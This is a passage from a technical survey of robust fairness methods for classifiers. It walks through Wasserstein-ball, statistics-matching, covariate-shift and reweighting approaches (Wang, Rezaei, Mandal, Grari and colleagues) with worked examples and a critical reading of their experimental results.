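Because the shares are fixed, the adversary must move as much probability mass into each group as out of it. Among the ten applicants of the first section, the classifier accepts five of six in group 1 and three of four in group 0. The adversary can swap the recorded groups of the rejected member of group 1 and an accepted member of group 0. The true positive rates become 6/6 and 2/4, so the gap rises from 0.083 to 0.5. This swap requires γ = 0.2 because it changes two of the ten records. With γ = 0.05, the adversary can swap only a quarter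 of the probability mass of each of these two people, but this still raises the gap to 0.19.

Since γ is a proportion of the whole sample, the same γ allows a larger share of a small group to change. If qualified members of group 0 make up 2% of the sample, γ = 0.04 is enough to replace all of them with people recorded in group 1. A strict fairness constraint then has to hold for almost any composition of the smaller group.

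In the journal version's experiments on real data, the transport cost of changing a record's group or label is 0.5. Wang and colleagues first choose the radius and then, if it is at least 0.5, try values of γ from 0 to 0.05. They choose both using validation data from the same possibly faulty records. The main experiments also add no deliberate errors to the records, so they provide little evidence of how well the method protects against such errors.

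### Results with 300 training samples

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues compare the hinge model with and without a ball on real data. They trained on 300 people, trusted the records fully, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They chose the radius from 40 values between 0.005 and 5 by maximising validation accuracy minus half the fairness gap. Each cell below gives the accuracy, then the equal opportunity gap with its standard deviation. The last column gives results for the model of Taskesen and colleagues.

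| Dataset | Ordinary support vector machine | Fair hinge, no ball | Fair hinge, with ball | Robust logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.64; 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.57; 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.56; 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.57; 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.65; 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.65; 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.64; 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.64; 0.08 ± 0.06 |
| Drug | 0.80; 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.80; 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.79; 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.78; 0.03 ± 0.02 |
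| Adult | 0.80; 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.79; 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.79; 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.79; 0.06 ± 0.03 |

Adding the Wasserstein ball roughly halves the gap on COMPAS, Arrhythmia and Drug, and lowers accuracy by one percentage point on each. It does not change the average gap on Adult. The robust logistic model does better on Drug and worse on the other three datasets.

The comparison somewhat favours the robust version, because Wang and colleagues tune its radius using the actual gap but keep ζ at 1.1 for both versions. A larger radius tightens the limit on the weights and the mean scores, and a lower ζ might have much the same effect without a Wasserstein ball. The comparison also lacks a robust hinge model without the fairness constraint, so one cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the weight limit alone.

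On Wang and colleagues' selection criterion, giving everybody the more common label would score 0.53 on COMPAS, 0.78 on Drug, 0.75 on Adult and 0.54 on Arrhythmia, based on the class shares in the journal version. The robust hinge model scores 0.53, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.62 respectively, based on the averages in the table. It is clearly better than a constant prediction on Arrhythmia and slightly better on Adult, but no better on COMPAS or Drug.

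### Results with 100 training samples

The journal version also tests the binary model on real data, with 100 training samples and 50 repetitions. The COMPAS results are the best evidence for constraining actual decisions, because the binary model had a gap of 0.17, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary support vector machine, while its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 0.62 instead of 0.63. The hinge model had a smaller gap, 0.15, but an accuracy of only 0.58. On Arrhythmia, the binary model did slightly worse than the hinge model, with a gap of 0.08 instead of 0.06 and an accuracy of 0.61 instead of 0.62.

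The results on German Credit are harder to use. The binary model had a gap of 0.03, an accuracy of 0.71 and an F1 score of 0.82. But 70% of the people in the original dataset are good credit risks, so accepting everybody would give an accuracy of 0.70, the same F1 score and no gap. The paper also lists only 40% of the labels as positive, which is incompatible with the reported accuracy and F1 score.

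For Adult and Drug, where most labels are negative, Wang and colleagues trained their two models to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, which discourages rejecting nearly everybody. On Drug, the reported averages imply that their hinge model accepted about 71% of people with a positive label, while the robust logistic model accepted about 18%. The hinge model's fairness gap was almost the same as the logistic model's (0.08 and 0.07), but its accuracy was lower (0.70 and 0.78). On Adult, the hinge model had the larger gap, 0.15 compared with 0.10. The logistic model was not trained with a balanced objective, so much of the difference between the models probably comes from the objective and not from the fairness constraint.

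The journal version's results for the real datasets include DOB+, which has no ambiguity set, but omit the non-robust versions of the binary and hinge models. But in a separate comparison on COMPAS, with 50 training samples and a range of tolerances, the robust versions of both models traded off accuracy and fairness better than the non-robust ones.

### Running times

In the preprint, training on 1,000 people from Adult took about 810 seconds for the binary model, 92 for the robust logistic model and 0.15 for the hinge model. The binary model without a ball took 769 seconds, so the ball adds little to its running time.

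The journal version used a larger radius and allowed 1% of the records to change, which made the binary model much slower. On Adult, it took 265 seconds for 100 people, and for 250 or more the solver did not reach an optimum within two hours. For 1,000 people, the logistic model took 86 seconds and the hinge model took 0.16 seconds. The binary model can therefore use only a small fraction of a dataset the size of Adult, so its stricter control of the gap comes with more sampling error.

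## Statistics matching and the truncated logistic classifier

The binary program of the last section took 265 seconds to train on 100 people from the Adult dataset. The classifier of Rezaei and colleagues takes about five seconds to train on more than 30,000 people from the same dataset, including testing. Its training problem is convex and has no binary variables. The classifier uses a form of statistics matching in which the adversary can choose only the label probabilities, and these must reproduce the training averages of selected features.

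### Logistic regression as the solution of a game

Let pᵢ be the predictor's probability that person i has a positive label, and qᵢ the adversary's. The log-loss game is

min over p of max over q of (1/N) Σᵢ [ −qᵢ log pᵢ − (1 − qᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

In the usual version, the adversary must satisfy Σ qᵢxᵢ = Σ yᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the recorded label (1 or 0) and xᵢ includes a constant 1. The expected number of positive labels and the expected total of each feature among people with positive labels then match the data.

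The best predictor in this game is ordinary logistic regression. With weights θ, a logistic predictor's log-loss on a person with label y is log(1 + e^(θᵀx)) − yθᵀx. Averaged over the adversary's labels, the second term depends on q only through Σ qᵢxᵢ, which is fixed. The adversary therefore cannot change a logistic predictor's loss, so the predictor's worst-case loss equals its training loss.

No other predictor does better against the adversary. At the weights that minimise the training loss, the derivative is zero, so Σ pᵢxᵢ = Σ yᵢxᵢ. The predictor's probabilities therefore satisfy the matching condition, and the adversary can choose them as q. Any other prediction then has a higher expected log-loss, because expected log-loss under q is lowest when the prediction equals q.

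The solution is also the most uncertain of the label probabilities that match the averages, as measured by entropy. Grünwald and Dawid set out the general result in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004), and *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) describes the two problems as completely equivalent. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise the approach, and they note that every minimax method has its own problems.

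Suppose three people have x = −1, 0 and 1, and only the middle one has a positive label. Logistic regression gives each of them a 1/3 probability of a positive label, with a loss of 0.64. A more flexible model might predict 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with a training loss of 0.14. But the adversary can give the outer two a probability of 1/2 and the middle one 0, since this leaves both Σ qᵢ and Σ qᵢxᵢ unchanged. This raises the flexible model's loss to 1.34, while logistic regression's loss stays at 0.64.

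Statistics matching thus protects against relying on patterns in the labels that the chosen averages do not capture. If the adversary also had to match the average of x²y, it could only reproduce the recorded labels, so the method would add no protection. Allowing the averages to differ slightly from the data gives the adversary more freedom, which adds a penalty on large weights. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) derives regularised logistic regression in this way.

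### Caps and floors

Rezaei and colleagues keep this adversary and require the predictor to be fair on the training sample. For demographic parity, the mean of pᵢ must be the same in both groups. The same constraint made Taskesen and colleagues' problem non-convex, because they required every pᵢ to come from a logistic formula. Rezaei and colleagues let the predictor give each training person any probability, so the constraint is linear.

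The solution uses two kinds of multiplier. The weights θ enforce the matching of averages, and a single number λ enforces fairness. Write hᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀxᵢ)) for the logistic probability, and π₁ and π₀ for the groups' shares of the sample. If group 1 has the higher mean, λ is positive. It adds a cost of λpᵢ/π₁ for each member of group 1 and a reward of λpᵢ/π₀ for each member of group 0. With both multipliers given, one can solve for each person separately:

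- If both labels would serve the adversary equally well, the predictor uses the logistic probability hᵢ.
- If the adversary makes a member of group 1 certain to be positive, the predictor minimises −log p + λp/π₁. The minimum is at p = π₁/λ, which acts as a cap.
- If the adversary makes a member of group 0 certain to be negative, the predictor minimises −log(1 − p) − λp/π₀. The minimum is at p = 1 − π₀/λ, which acts as a floor.

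The predictor is therefore a truncated logistic regression:

pᵢ = min(hᵢ, π₁/λ) in group 1, and pᵢ = max(hᵢ, 1 − π₀/λ) in group 0

If group 0 has the higher mean, the groups swap roles. If the logistic probabilities are already fair, λ is 0 and nothing changes.

Suppose that the groups are of equal size and have four members each:

| | Group 1 | Mean | Group 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probabilities | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4 |
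| Truncated probabilities | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.475 |
| Adversary's probabilities | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.65 | 0.8625 | 0.35, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0875 |

The search for λ starts with a cap of 1 and a floor of 0 and moves them towards each other. The means differ by 0.175 at a cap of 0.8 and a floor of 0.2, and by 0.1 at 0.7 and 0.3. They are equal at a cap of 0.6 and a floor of 0.4, where λ = 0.5/0.6 = 0.833. The published algorithm searches in the same way, sorting the probabilities in each group and moving from one to the next, so even a large sample takes little time.

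The last row of the table comes from the formulas qᵢ = pᵢ(1 + λ(1 − pᵢ)/π₁) for group 1 and qᵢ = pᵢ(1 − λ(1 − pᵢ)/π₀) for group 0. Because the predictor has to treat the groups alike, the adversary gains by making their labels as different as it can. If the logistic probabilities come from an ordinary logistic regression with the group among its features, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have positive labels in the data. The adversary's shares, 86% and 9%, are too far apart. Training therefore keeps updating θ, with a new λ at each step, until the adversary's averages match the data.

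### Equal means and equal decisions

The truncation equalises the mean probabilities but changes no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier still accepts two of the four people in group 1 and one of the four in group 0. The acceptance rates would be equal in expectation only if the lender accepted each person at random with probability pᵢ.

This always happens with groups of equal size. The cap and the floor then add up to 1, and the means can be equal only if the cap is at least as high as the floor. So the cap is above 0.5 and the floor is below it, except when both are exactly 0.5. Any improvement at a threshold of 0.5 has to come from the change in θ.

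When the groups differ in size, truncation can make the decisions less fair. Suppose group 1 makes up 90% of the sample and the logistic probabilities within each group are as before. The method now leaves group 1's probabilities unchanged and raises the floor for group 0 to 0.567, with λ = 0.231, because changing predictions for a tenth of the people adds less to the average log-loss. Both groups then have a mean probability of 0.6, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier accepts everybody in group 0 and half of group 1. Truncation therefore changes the gap in acceptance rates from 0.25 in favour of group 1 to 0.5 in favour of group 0. Training would adjust θ here too, but the fairness constraint does not exclude such an outcome.

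Truncation also removes information. The two highest probabilities in group 1 of the table were 0.9 and 0.8. Both are now 0.6, so a lender with money for only one of these two people can no longer tell who is the better risk.

The method needs each applicant's group to make a prediction, since an applicant with a logistic probability of 0.9 gets 0.6 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 0. This rules the method out where the lender does not record the sensitive attribute or the law forbids using it. Rezaei and colleagues suggest estimating the group from the other features, but leave that to future work.

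### When fairness depends on the true label

For equal opportunity, the cap and the floor apply only to qualified people, and π₁ and π₀ are the shares of qualified members of each group. Equalized odds adds a second constraint, with its own multiplier, for unqualified people. In training, the labels are known. A new applicant's label is not, so the method computes one prediction for the case where the applicant is qualified and another for the case where they are not, and blends the two:

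p = r × p(if qualified) + (1 − r) × p(if unqualified)

The weight r is an estimate of the probability that the applicant is qualified, and it comes from the adversary. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the adversary's probabilities of a positive label in the two cases. Consistency requires r = rq⁺ + (1 − r)q⁻, which gives

r = q⁻ / (1 − q⁺ + q⁻)

The blending treats the groups differently. Suppose the method enforces equal opportunity with a cap of 0.6 and a floor of 0.4. An applicant from group 1 with a logistic probability of 0.8 is above the cap, so q⁺ is 1. This makes r equal to 1, and the prediction is the full cap, 0.6. An applicant from group 0 with a logistic probability of 0.2 is below the floor, so q⁺ is 0 and r = 0.2/1.2 = 0.167. The prediction is 0.167 × 0.4 + 0.833 × 0.2 = 0.233, so the floor raises this applicant's probability by only 0.033.

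During training, the fairness constraint uses a probability of 0.4 for a qualified person at the floor, but the method would give the same person 0.233 if they applied as a new customer. So when the floor affects many people, the mean probabilities of qualified people can differ between the groups even on the training sample. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is an approximation and argue from their test results that it does little harm.

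### Convexity and convergence

Rezaei and colleagues prove that the training objective is convex in θ. For a fixed λ, each person's loss is the usual log-loss with part of the curve replaced by a straight line. In group 1, the line begins where the probability reaches the cap. The slope of log(1 + e^s), where s is the score θᵀx, rises to the cap at that point, then jumps to 1 on the line. Because the slope never decreases, the loss is convex. For each θ, the method uses the λ that maximises the objective, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Standard algorithms therefore find a best θ, which several rival methods cannot guarantee.

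The convergence theorem covers the ideal case in which the method has data on the whole population and features rich enough to express any pattern in the labels. Matching the averages then forces the adversary to use the true label probabilities, so the method returns the fair predictor with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from them. Here, that divergence is the extra expected log-loss compared with predicting the true probabilities.

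The theorem gives no convergence rate or finite-sample bound. With simple averages of ten or so features, the adversary keeps some freedom no matter how much data there is. A companion theorem for criteria that depend on the label shows that r becomes the true probability of being qualified in the same limit, but it does not show that the blended predictions satisfy equal opportunity exactly.

### Results on Adult, COMPAS and Law

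Rezaei and colleagues tested demographic parity and equalized odds on Adult, COMPAS and Law, a dataset from a study of US law students. The task in Law is to predict who passes the bar exam, and the sensitive attribute is race. They randomly split each dataset 20 times into 70% training and 30% test data, and gave every method access to the sensitive attribute.

Rezaei and colleagues compared their classifier mainly with two other methods. The constraint-based method of Zafar and colleagues limits the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score, and the reduction method of Agarwal and colleagues (2018) trains a randomised mixture of classifiers on reweighted data. For demographic parity, Rezaei and colleagues added a method that resamples the training data so that label and group are independent. For equalized odds, they added the post-processing of Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016),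 which randomly changes some of a trained classifier's decisions. In the table, "trade-off" means the increase in error over plain logistic regression relative to the fairness gained.

| Dataset | Records | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Lower error and smaller gap than every fair rival | Best trade-off |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | Best trade-off | Best trade-off |
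| Law | 20,649 | No clear winner | Competitive |

On the Law dataset, no other method was significantly better than the truncated classifier on both error and fairness, but the truncated classifier was not clearly better than the others either. Post-processing equalled or beat it on equalized odds but had much higher error. The truncated classifier took about 5 seconds on one split of the Adult dataset, compared with 80 for the constraint-based method and 100 for the reduction method.

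A ratio of error to fairness can favour a method that improves fairness very little. Lowering the gap by 0.02 with 0.001 of extra error gives a better ratio than lowering it by 0.15 with 0.01 of extra error, but many users would prefer the second result. The Adult result for demographic parity is stronger evidence, because the truncated classifier beat the other fair classifiers on both error and fairness.

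The experiments provide little evidence about robustness. Plain logistic regression is already the robust solution without fairness constraints, and the main competing methods also build on logistic regression, so the comparison shows how well each method adds fairness to it. The test data also came from the same source as the training data. The training sets had between 4,300 and 31,700 people, whereas those in the Wasserstein experiments had 100 to 300, so the results are not comparable with those in the last two sections.

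### Fairness on a different population

*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested the truncated classifier on test populations that differed from the training data. On German Credit, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the equal opportunity gaps of the truncated classifier and the post-processing method both tended to grow as that difference increased.

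Their remedy applies to covariate shift, in which the mix of features and groups changes but the probability of a positive label, given features and group, stays the same. For example, a bank that opens in a new area might have fewer female applicants there, but applicants with the same features and sex are as likely to repay as in the old area. The bank has labelled records from the old area (the source). Its applications from the new area (the target) are unlabelled but include the sensitive attribute.

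In the revised game, the adversary still matches averages on the source data, but the log-loss now counts people in the target population. Without fairness, the solution is a method that Anqi Liu and Brian Ziebart published in 2014:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(x) θᵀx)), where d(x) = (source density at x) / (target density at x)

The method makes cautious predictions about types of applicant that are rare in the source data. For an applicant with a score θᵀx of 2, the predicted probability is 0.88 if the applicant's type is equally common in the source and target populations, 0.62 if it is a quarter as common in the source as in the target, and 0.52 if it is a twentieth as common. Importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, would instead give each source record in the last case a weight of 20, so a few records could dominate the training.

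Adding equal opportunity is harder than before because nobody knows who is qualified in the target data. Rezaei and colleagues use the adversary's labels in place of the missing ones. They add the resulting difference in true positive rates, multiplied by a penalty weight μ, to the objective. A further constraint ties the adversary to an estimate, taken from the 2014 method, of how many qualified people each group has in the target population. The predictor no longer has an explicit formula, but a binary search finds each probability quickly.

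A second binary search looks for the μ at which the difference in true positive rates is zero under the adversary's labels. This comes closer to robust fairness than a check on the training sample, because the labels come from an adversary and the features from the new population. It does not guarantee fairness in the worst case, since other labels that match the same averages could produce a gap.

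Demographic parity does not depend on labels, so the classifier can directly satisfy it on the target applicants. The method then reduces to truncated logistic regression, with the cap and floor set using the target data.

Rezaei and colleagues drew shifted samples from COMPAS, German Credit, Drug and Arrhythmia, ten times at each of three strengths of shift. Their method had the smallest average equal opportunity gap in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and shift. In four of those 10, its error was also no higher than that of any of the six rival methods.

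The results on single datasets are more mixed. On COMPAS, the best μ was close to zero under the stronger shifts, so the fairness penalty had almost no effect, and two of the competing methods performed almost as well. On Drug, the method's gap was high under the mildest shift and became smaller than those of the competing methods only as the shift grew. On Arrhythmia, the method had the smallest gap but slightly higher error.

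The method depends on the density ratio d(x), which is hard to estimate with many features. Rezaei and colleagues found the Drug results very sensitive to it. They estimated the densities from only the first two principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. But they had also created the shift along the first component, so the estimate was certain to cover it. A real change in the applicants could lie in a direction that the two components miss.

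### Later work on the same game

In *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) mainly object that densities are hard to estimate. They consider the case where very few unlabelled target records are available. They add a weighted entropy term on those records to the training loss and learn the weights through a minimax problem, so the weights come to act as density ratios without any density estimation. For fairness, they train a neural network whose internal representations have similar distributions in the two groups, as measured by the type-2 Wasserstein distance, which requires no target labels. They report the best trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds among the methods they compared.

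Havaldar and colleagues also describe a harder case, asymmetric covariate shift, in which one group changes a great deal and the other hardly at all. This is likely when the training data cover only part of a smaller group. If a network then matches the groups' representations on the target data, it may place the shifted group in a region where all the labelled examples come from the other group, so the classifier learns nothing about the shifted group there. Combining the matching with an existing distributionally robust loss did not work as well as Havaldar and colleagues' own method.

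*Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (2021) applies the game to rankings such as search results. A fair predictor chooses a probability for every possible ordering, and the adversary chooses how useful the items are while matching the feature averages of the training data.

Another line of work replaces the log-loss with the probability of an error. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that minimise the highest error probability among all distributions whose feature averages lie within a tolerance of the estimates. This adversary may change features as well as labels. If the true distribution is in the set, the optimal value is an upper bound on the true error. The log-loss game does not provide this bound. The formulation of minimax risk classifiers has no fairness constraint. In *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*,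 Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) try to obtain fairness guarantees without group labels through their choice of the set.

### Mean-and-covariance sets

Fair classifiers that guard against every feature distribution with given means and covariances are very rare, and there may be no published example. The closest existing methods are robust classifiers that do not address fairness, fair classifiers without an ambiguity set, and one robust and fair method that is not a classifier.

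The oldest robust classifier of this kind is the minimax probability machine, which Lanckriet and colleagues published in 2002. *A Unified Robust Classification Model* (2012) explains that this classifier uses only the mean and covariance matrix of each class and maximises the share of correct decisions under the worst distribution with those values. If the mean score of a class is k standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, then by Cantelli's inequality at least k²/(1 + k²) of the class is classified correctly. The training problem is convex, and standard solvers can handle it.

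A fairness constraint would fit into this framework, but it would be very strict. If the mean and covariance are fixed for the qualified members of each group, and both mean scores are above the threshold, the adversary can bring one group's true positive rate close to 1 while lowering the other's to k²/(1 + k²), where k is the number of standard deviations between that group's mean score and the threshold. The worst-case gap is therefore 1/(1 + k²), using the smaller of the two groups' values of k.

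A tolerance of 0.1 requires k to be at least 3 in both groups. If the scores were normally distributed, the classifier would have to either accept about 99.9% of the qualified people in each group or reject nearly all of them, with both means at least three standard deviations below the threshold. This strictness may be why nobody seems to have pursued the idea.

The recent paper *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* combines a mean-and-covariance set with a second ambiguity set to train a neural network that predicts credit default. The first set places fixed limits on the moments of the continuous features, the second is a total variation ball for the categorical features, and the adversary must stay inside both. With 6,000 records, combining the sets roughly halved the distance from the best achievable result, compared with using either set alone. The experiment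 has no fairness requirement, but such a combination would also exclude many of the implausible distributions that make a fairness constraint so strict.

Some fair classifiers compare groups using means and covariances, without an adversary. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* limits how much the groups' scores can differ in mean and variance. The variance constraint makes the problem non-convex, and the algorithm converges only to a local minimum. Ye and colleagues use each group's mean and covariance to bound the type-2 Wasserstein distance between the groups' outcomes. The bound came very close to the true optimum in their numerical study, but computing it is NP-hard even for two groups.

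The most closely related method that is both robust and fair is for principal component analysis, which summarises many features by a few directions. *Distributionally Robust Fair Principal Components via Geodesic Descents* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2022) penalises the difference between the groups' mean reconstruction errors. A person's reconstruction error is the squared distance between their features and the summary of those features. The adversary may change each group's mean and covariance within a radius ε, so a mean error of e can rise to (√e + √ε)² or fall to (√e − √ε)². With mean errors of 9 and 4 and a radius of 0.25 for both groups, the gap can grow from 5 to 12.25 − 2.25 = 10.

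The formula is this simple because average squared error, unlike a true positive rate, depends only on means and covariances. An analyst could use the robust components as inputs to a classifier, but a small gap in reconstruction error does not bound the gap in the classifier's decisions.

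## Fairness under every reweighting of the data

The truncated logistic classifier of the last section satisfies its fairness constraint on the training sample, but reweighting that sample can make it violate the constraint. In the earlier COMPAS example from Mandal and colleagues, reweighting raised the demographic parity gap from at most 0.02 to at least 0.2 while hardly changing the distribution of any single feature.

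This can happen because a classifier responds to combinations of features. Suppose each racial group contains equal numbers of four kinds of defendant: young or old, with or without earlier convictions. The classifier gives the favourable prediction only to old defendants without convictions, so its acceptance rate is 25% in both groups. A reweighting then raises the shares of old defendants without convictions and young defendants with convictions in group 1 to 35% each, and lowers the other two shares to 15% each. The acceptance rate in group 1 rises to 35%. The opposite change in group 0 lowers its rate to 15%, so the gap is 0.2. Half of each group is still old and half still has convictions, so comparing the original and reweighted data one feature at a time would show no difference.

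Mandal and colleagues therefore want the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss among those whose gap stays within a tolerance under every weighting.

### Two nested games

The outer game concerns the loss and starts with equal weights. In each round, the adversary raises each person's weight in proportion to the current classifier's loss on that person, then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they sum to 1. The learner then chooses a new classifier that has a low loss under these weights and is fair under all weights. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. According to the theorem, the mixture's worst-case loss is within √(2/T) + α of the best achievable, where α is the error in the learner's move. For 2,000 rounds, the first term is about 0.03.

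The learner's move is the difficult part, because "fair under all weights" means infinitely many constraints. Mandal and colleagues first round each weight up to a grid on which neighbouring values differ by a factor of 1 + γ. If the gap is at most ε for all weights on the grid, it is at most ε + 4γ for all weights. With 2,000 people and γ = 0.01, each person's weight can take about 1,300 values, so there are 1,300²⁰⁰⁰ possible weightings. These are too many to list, so the learner's move is computed through an inner game that doesn't require listing them.

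In the inner game, the adversary looks for the weights that violate fairness most. Once the adversary has guessed the group shares π₁ and π₀, the difference in acceptance rates is linear in the weights:

(1/π₁) Σ over group 1 of wᵢhᵢ − (1/π₀) Σ over group 0 of wᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the probability that the classifier accepts person i. A linear program finds the weights that maximise this difference. The algorithm solves one program in each direction for each guess on a grid of shares, and keeps the worst result. The number of programs grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of people.

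If the worst gap exceeds the tolerance, the adversary attaches a penalty B to it. When group 1 has the higher rate, accepting person i adds Bwᵢ/π₁ to the learner's loss if they belong to group 1 and subtracts Bwᵢ/π₀ if they belong to group 0. The learner must now solve a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which the losses for accepting and rejecting vary from person to person. This problem is NP-hard in general, but good heuristics exist, and Mandal and colleagues use logistic regression. The learner responds to the sum of all the penalties so far, which keeps it from alternating between responses to the latest two.

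After on the order of n/ε² inner rounds, the loss is within order ε of the best fair classifier's loss, and the fairness gap is at most 2ε under every weighting. The proof uses exactly 36n/ε² rounds and a penalty of B = 3M/ε, where M is the largest possible loss on one person.

### Why the output is a mixture

Suppose the data contain one person from each group, and the learner can choose between a classifier that accepts only the first person and one that accepts only the second. Either classifier gives a gap of 1, and the adversary's penalty then makes the learner switch to the other. If the learner instead picks between them with equal probability, each person is accepted with probability 0.5, and no reweighting can create a gap. A single linear classifier usually cannot reproduce these probabilities, because averaging the decisions of two linear classifiers does not in general give the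 decisions of a third. The algorithm therefore returns all the classifiers it has trained and picks one at random for each decision, so two applicants with identical features may get different answers.

Mandal and colleagues define the gap of a mixture as the average of its members' gaps, which would still be 1 in this example. Their proofs instead use the difference between the average acceptance rates, which is 0, so the guarantee applies to acceptance probabilities.

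### What the full set requires

With any tolerance below 1, the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy demographic parity under every weighting are those that give everyone in the training data the same decision. With unrestricted weights, the worst gap is the highest acceptance probability in one group minus the lowest in the other. The linear programs then have the same obvious solution for every guess of the shares, so searching over shares is useful only if the weights are limited.

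Random mixtures hardly relax the requirement. With a tolerance of 0.05, two people from different groups can differ by at most 0.05 in their acceptance probabilities, and two people from the same group by at most 0.1. If the groups are equally large and half of each is qualified, expected accuracy on the training data is at most 52.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023) saw this in practice in *On the Fairness ROAD*. When they removed the limit on the weights from their method, training on COMPAS produced a model that predicted the average label for everybody.

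### Results on four datasets

Mandal and colleagues tested their algorithm on samples of about 2,000 records each from the Adult, COMPAS, Law, and Communities and Crime datasets. The Communities and Crime task is to predict which US communities have high rates of violent crime, and the sensitive attribute is whether most residents are white. They compared the algorithm with plain logistic regression and three fair methods, including the reduction and post-processing methods from the last section, and averaged the results over five random splits.

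The test adversary was much weaker than the one in the theory because it had to keep every weight between (1 − ε)/n and (1 + ε)/n and leave the group shares unchanged. On most datasets, the robust classifier's fairness gap grew more slowly with ε than the other classifiers' gaps, under both demographic parity and equalized odds. This robustness reduced accuracy on the unweighted test data by up to 5% to 10%. Its unweighted fairness gaps were about the same as those of the other methods, except on COMPAS, where the difference was as large as 12%.

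The theoretical guarantee does not cover the trained classifiers. Mandal and colleagues used five inner rounds for demographic parity and ten for equalized odds, with penalties B of at most 1. With about 1,280 training examples, a tolerance of 0.1 and a maximum loss of 1, the theorem requires 4.6 million rounds and B = 30. Stopping early probably kept the classifiers useful, since full compliance would have pushed them towards a constant prediction.

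If a classifier accepts a share r of a group, the adversary in this test can move that rate up or down by ε times the smaller of r and 1 − r. With rates of 0.5 in both groups, the demographic parity gap grows from 0 to ε, but with rates of 0.1 it grows only to 0.2ε. A deterministic classifier can therefore appear more robust just by accepting very few people or nearly everybody. A mixture can do so by giving members of the same group similar acceptance probabilities. Slow growth is a good result only if the classifier still separates qualified from unqualified people, so the loss of accuracy is important.

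### Limits on individual weights

The obvious remedy is to limit the weights during training as well. For a χ² ball of radius ρ with fixed group shares, the bound from the section on ambiguity sets leads to a simple formula for demographic parity. If r₁ and r₀ are the acceptance rates in the data, and the radius is small enough that no weight would have to become negative, then

worst-case gap = gap in the data + √( ρ [ r₁(1 − r₁)/π₁ + r₀(1 − r₀)/π₀ ] )

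With a radius of 3.84/N, the added term is again the usual 95% margin of error, so the gap in the data plus this margin must stay within the tolerance. For groups of 600 and 400 people with rates near 0.5, the margin is 0.063, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows a gap of at most 0.037 in the data.

For groups of 950 and 50, no classifier with acceptance rates near 0.5 can satisfy the constraint, because the margin at those rates is 0.142. A classifier with rates near 0.1 still can, since its margin is only 0.085. Even a moderate limit on the weights therefore favours acceptance rates near 0 or 1 when one group is small.

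Sometimes the analyst knows why the weights might be wrong. If some people were more likely than others to enter the sample, each person's correct weight is proportional to the inverse of their probability of inclusion. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) allows for errors in estimating these unknown probabilities by training against their worst case. If a person's estimated probability is 0.5 and the true one is between 0.4 and 0.6, the correct weight before rescaling is between 0.83 and 1.25 times the estimated one. Such a range is easier to defend than an arbitrary radius. However, the method replaces the parity constraint with one on the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the distance from the decision boundary, so it has the weaknesses of that surrogate.

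Total variation sets also limit reweighting. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) uses them to handle wrong group labels. The next section covers wrong labels and reweighting that targets only the loss.

### Reweighting towards unfair regions

Grari and colleagues keep the group shares fixed and penalise the adversary for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old, rather than setting a strict limit. Their method, ROAD, can train neural networks. It measures unfairness indirectly, using a second model that predicts each person's group from the classifier's output. The adversary gives more weight to people whose group is easy to predict this way.

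In the simpler version of the method, the best weight for person i within each group is proportional to e^(−Lᵢ/τ), where Lᵢ is the second model's loss on that person and τ is the penalty on divergence. For three people with losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, τ = 0.5 multiplies their weights by 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27, while τ = 5 multiplies them by 1.10, 1.00 and 0.90. As τ approaches 0, the weight in each group concentrates on the person whose group is easiest to guess, which is how the constant model above arose. In the main version, a neural network produces the weights, so people with similar features tend to get similar weights.

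Requiring fairness under every reweighting is meant to find gaps that the overall average hides. A model can satisfy demographic parity in the whole population while treating men and women very differently among the few older people in it. Looking only at a subgroup is a reweighting that gives everyone else zero weight. If the subgroup contains a tenth of each sensitive group, its members' weights rise tenfold and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original distribution is log 10, or about 2.3.

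Grari and colleagues divided the test data into subgroups that were not specified during training, for example by age and gender on COMPAS, and measured the largest demographic parity gap within any subgroup. Among models with an overall gap of at most 0.05, ROAD mostly gave the best trade-off between accuracy and this largest subgroup gap on the COMPAS, Law and German Credit datasets.

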